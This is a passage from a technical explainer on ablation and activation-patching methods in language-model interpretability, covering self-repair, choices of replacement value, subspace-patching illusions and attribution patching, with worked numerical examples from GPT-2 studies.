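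Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup components because it was trained with dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

#### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation on ordinary text instead of a single task. They define self-repair as

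change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Later components sometimes compensated for almost none of the ablated head's effect and sometimes overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. A fixed correction therefore can't recover a head's direct effect from an ablation result.

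Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation, without any later head or neuron responding. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector, which enlarges every logit. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then in the absence of any other response

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect.

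Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, and it may be too high because they set negative percentages to zero before averaging, which raises the average of a noisy quantity. Their summary also describes the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The same 2% change in scale would add only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, so normalisation probably explains little of the effect Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the name mover heads.

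#### Cancellation that looks like repair

Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has taken over. In over 40% of the cases Rushing and Nanda examined for one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect, though which neuron this was varied between prompts.

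Such opposition also occurs between whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first, so the length of a layer's output overstates how much of it later layers receive.

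When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer therefore also removes some of the correction that opposes it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so the pattern doesn't explain the backup name movers.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads respond to the same signal as the name movers, but normally don't copy the name because the name movers have already copied it. As evidence, the backup heads began copying names when given the residual vector that the name movers normally read. Not every head has a backup, though. For example, the model does not seem to compensate when induction heads are ablated.

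### What to put in a component's place

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences that contain three different names. A mean over the original sentences would have kept whatever they share, including the information that one name occurs twice. They avoided zeros because zeros gave noisy results. Setting an output to zero also removes any constant that later blocks depend on, as happens when massive activations are set to zero.

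Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can damage a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information or puts later blocks in a state that never occurred in training. To measure how much the model needs a component's information, researchers need an ablation that deletes that information with as little spoofing as possible.

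Suppose a component outputs 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and the model returns this number unchanged. Replacing it with 0 gives an average squared error of 122. Replacing it with the component's output on a random input gives 2, because the value is wrong by 2 half the time. Replacing it with the mean, 11, gives 1. All three replacements remove the same information, so the differences in error come from spoofing.

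The mean isn't always the best constant to replace a component's output with. Suppose a component outputs 1 or −1 equally often and the next step squares it, so the result is always 1. Replacing the output with its mean, 0, changes the result to 0, while replacing it with 1 leaves the result unchanged. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses gradient descent to search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. A random replacement chosen independently of the input can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because its average damage is an average over the damage done by constants.

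They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLP blocks, using the indirect-object task. The table's middle column gives each method's damage for the median component as a multiple of the damage from optimal ablation. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from patching in activations from a matched sentence with three different names.

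| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Value from another sentence in the task | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Mean over sentences with three names | 3.2 | 0.83 |
| Mean over the task's sentences | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Matched sentence with three names | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Optimal constant | 1.0 | 0.91 |

By this estimate, spoofing causes about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing a typical component. Zeroing also changes which components seem important, since its ranking of components is the least similar to the one from matched sentences.

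Optimal ablation is also limited, because it fits the constant to the task, and the constant can then supply information that all the task's sentences share. Wang and colleagues wanted their mean to exclude this information. Optimal ablation therefore measures how much the model needs the information that varies between sentences, and it may miss a component that signals to later blocks, in every sentence, that a name comes next.

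The choice of replacement can even reverse the conclusion about how good a whole circuit is. Li and Janson searched algorithmically for circuits that performed better than Wang and colleagues'. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than the original, so the original looked close to the best possible. With the other replacement methods, circuits with fewer connections than the original had 84–85% less error.

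"Resampling" can mean replacing activations with values from a matched sentence or from unrelated text, and values from unrelated text do much more damage. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the individual values inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% when the values were replaced with their means and to 48.0% with zeros, but to between 17.9% and 27.0% with values from random characters, tokens or generated text. Replacing each value with its most common level did the least damage, leaving accuracy at 51.3%.

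### Patching one direction can open an unused path

Patching a whole head or MLP block changes everything it carries, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, h the original activation and h′ the activation from another input, the patched activation is

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

Patching along a direction v replaces only the component of the activation h along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

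Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃. h₁ also follows the input but does not affect the output, while h₂ can affect the output but is always zero. The table shows the result of patching from the input 5 into the input 1, where the hidden values start as (1, 0, 1).

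| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the components along v are 1/√2 for the original and 5/√2 for the source. The patch adds their difference times v, which is (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The variation in h₁ therefore changes h₂ as well, setting it to 2, a value it never has on a real input. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃.

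#### The same effect in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues found no significant role for the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 residual coordinates, so at least 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in this block that, when patched, made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They then found a similar direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit.

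| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, only the part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

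Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, but patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction's effect also mostly disappeared when they removed the part of it that cannot reach the output, which corresponds to h₁ in the small network. The residual direction passed both checks. They conclude that the residual direction carries the position signal, while the MLP direction works through a dormant path.

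#### The objection to calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the second check would also reject the correct direction in the small network. The output weights the hidden values by (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction along this vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect.

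The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as a patch of the full subspace requires, gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the part of it that affects the output also lies along (0, 2, 1). The check therefore cannot identify the correct direction in a network with one output. It can be more informative in an MLP block, which writes to 768 coordinates.

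Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a direction with a component along these may still be a genuine representation. Makelov and colleagues accept that their small example is partly artificial, since rotating its hidden values makes the misleading direction play the role of h₃. But in GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

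Wu and colleagues also consider that a patch that switches 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and report switching about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the position signal, so a patch that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely switches the answer.

The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues' view that the MLP block does not normally carry the signal. Patching the whole block did not weaken the right answer. They could also find an even more effective direction to patch after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the patch's success can't depend on anything the block had learned.

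### Four kinds of evidence that can disagree

The indirect-object circuit is in a small model from 2019. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The study asked four questions about selected heads:

- Does removing the head damage one kind of question more than the others?
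- Can a simple classifier read the type of question, or the operation it asks for, from the head's activation?
- After ablation, does restoring the head's original activation repair the damage?
- Does moving the activation into another question make the model perform the first question's operation?

In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to time questions by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other questions. Restoring the leading head's activations while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then moved that head's activation from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338, so the patch was not transferring addition in particular.

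The study lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests and also went through the fourth. All eight failed the fourth because the patch did almost nothing, moved the answer the wrong way, or had an effect similar to that of the controls.

Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Quirke ablated the heads by setting their outputs to zero. If later blocks depend on a constant from a head, zeroing the head does damage and restoring it reverses that, but moving the constant to another question changes nothing because the head outputs the same constant there. Repeating the first and third tests, but replacing each head's output with its mean instead of zero, would show how many of the heads still pass.

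The failed transfers also do not prove that the models lack a reusable representation of an operation. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and only for attention heads. To check the method, Quirke added a vector known to represent a task to prompts that did not specify a task, and success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, which is closer to the conditions under which the heads were tested.

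### Estimating many patches at once

Patching every component takes a lot of compute because each patch needs a separate run, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch on a pair of texts from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation, which measures how sensitive the output is to it.

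In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied when this method misses important components. One cause is an attention weight close to 0 or 1. If a head chooses between two tokens and the first token's score is 6 higher, the first token gets 99.8% of the attention. A patch that makes its score 2 lower than the other token's cuts its share to 11.9%. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a drop of only about 2 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

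Cancellation is another cause. If a component adds 5 to the output directly but subtracts 4 through later layers, its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the subtraction by a quarter, the estimated total effect is zero. Components with backups are vulnerable to this error because their direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, then average the absolute values. In one test on Pythia 12B, this greatly improved the estimates for the three neurons that the basic method had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the errors. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

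Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose which components to actually patch. This removes false positives but can't recover components whose estimates were too low for them to be tested. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

Even a perfect estimate would only match the result of ordinary patching, so if backup heads fully compensate for a head, both methods give it a score near zero.

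### What a causal test should report

A researcher who claims that head 9.9 copies the right name should say what replaced its output and which sentences the replacement came from, because "we ablated the head" could describe tests whose measured damage differs ninefold. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing the output with zeros, since zeros change the length of the residual vector most. As an alternative safeguard, they suggest holding the normalisation scale constant.

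The output measure needs to be chosen with the same care. Patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 reduced the logit difference by 46.7% and switched the answer in 4.2% of cases, and either figure alone is misleading. Adding the probability of the right name would show whether a patch had made both names unlikely, which a logit difference can hide.

Controls should move the activation as far as the main test does, for example along a random direction or using another head's output rescaled to match. A claim about what the head carries also needs a control that keeps the proposed content fixed and changes everything else, such as Quirke's activations from questions with the same operation.

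A researcher can test head 9.9 by patching its direct path to the logits, ablating it alone, and ablating it together with the other name movers and their backups. If the direct effect were large but ablating the head alone did little damage, that would suggest compensation or cancellation. If the damage became large only when the backups were ablated too, the head would be one of several that can perform the same function.
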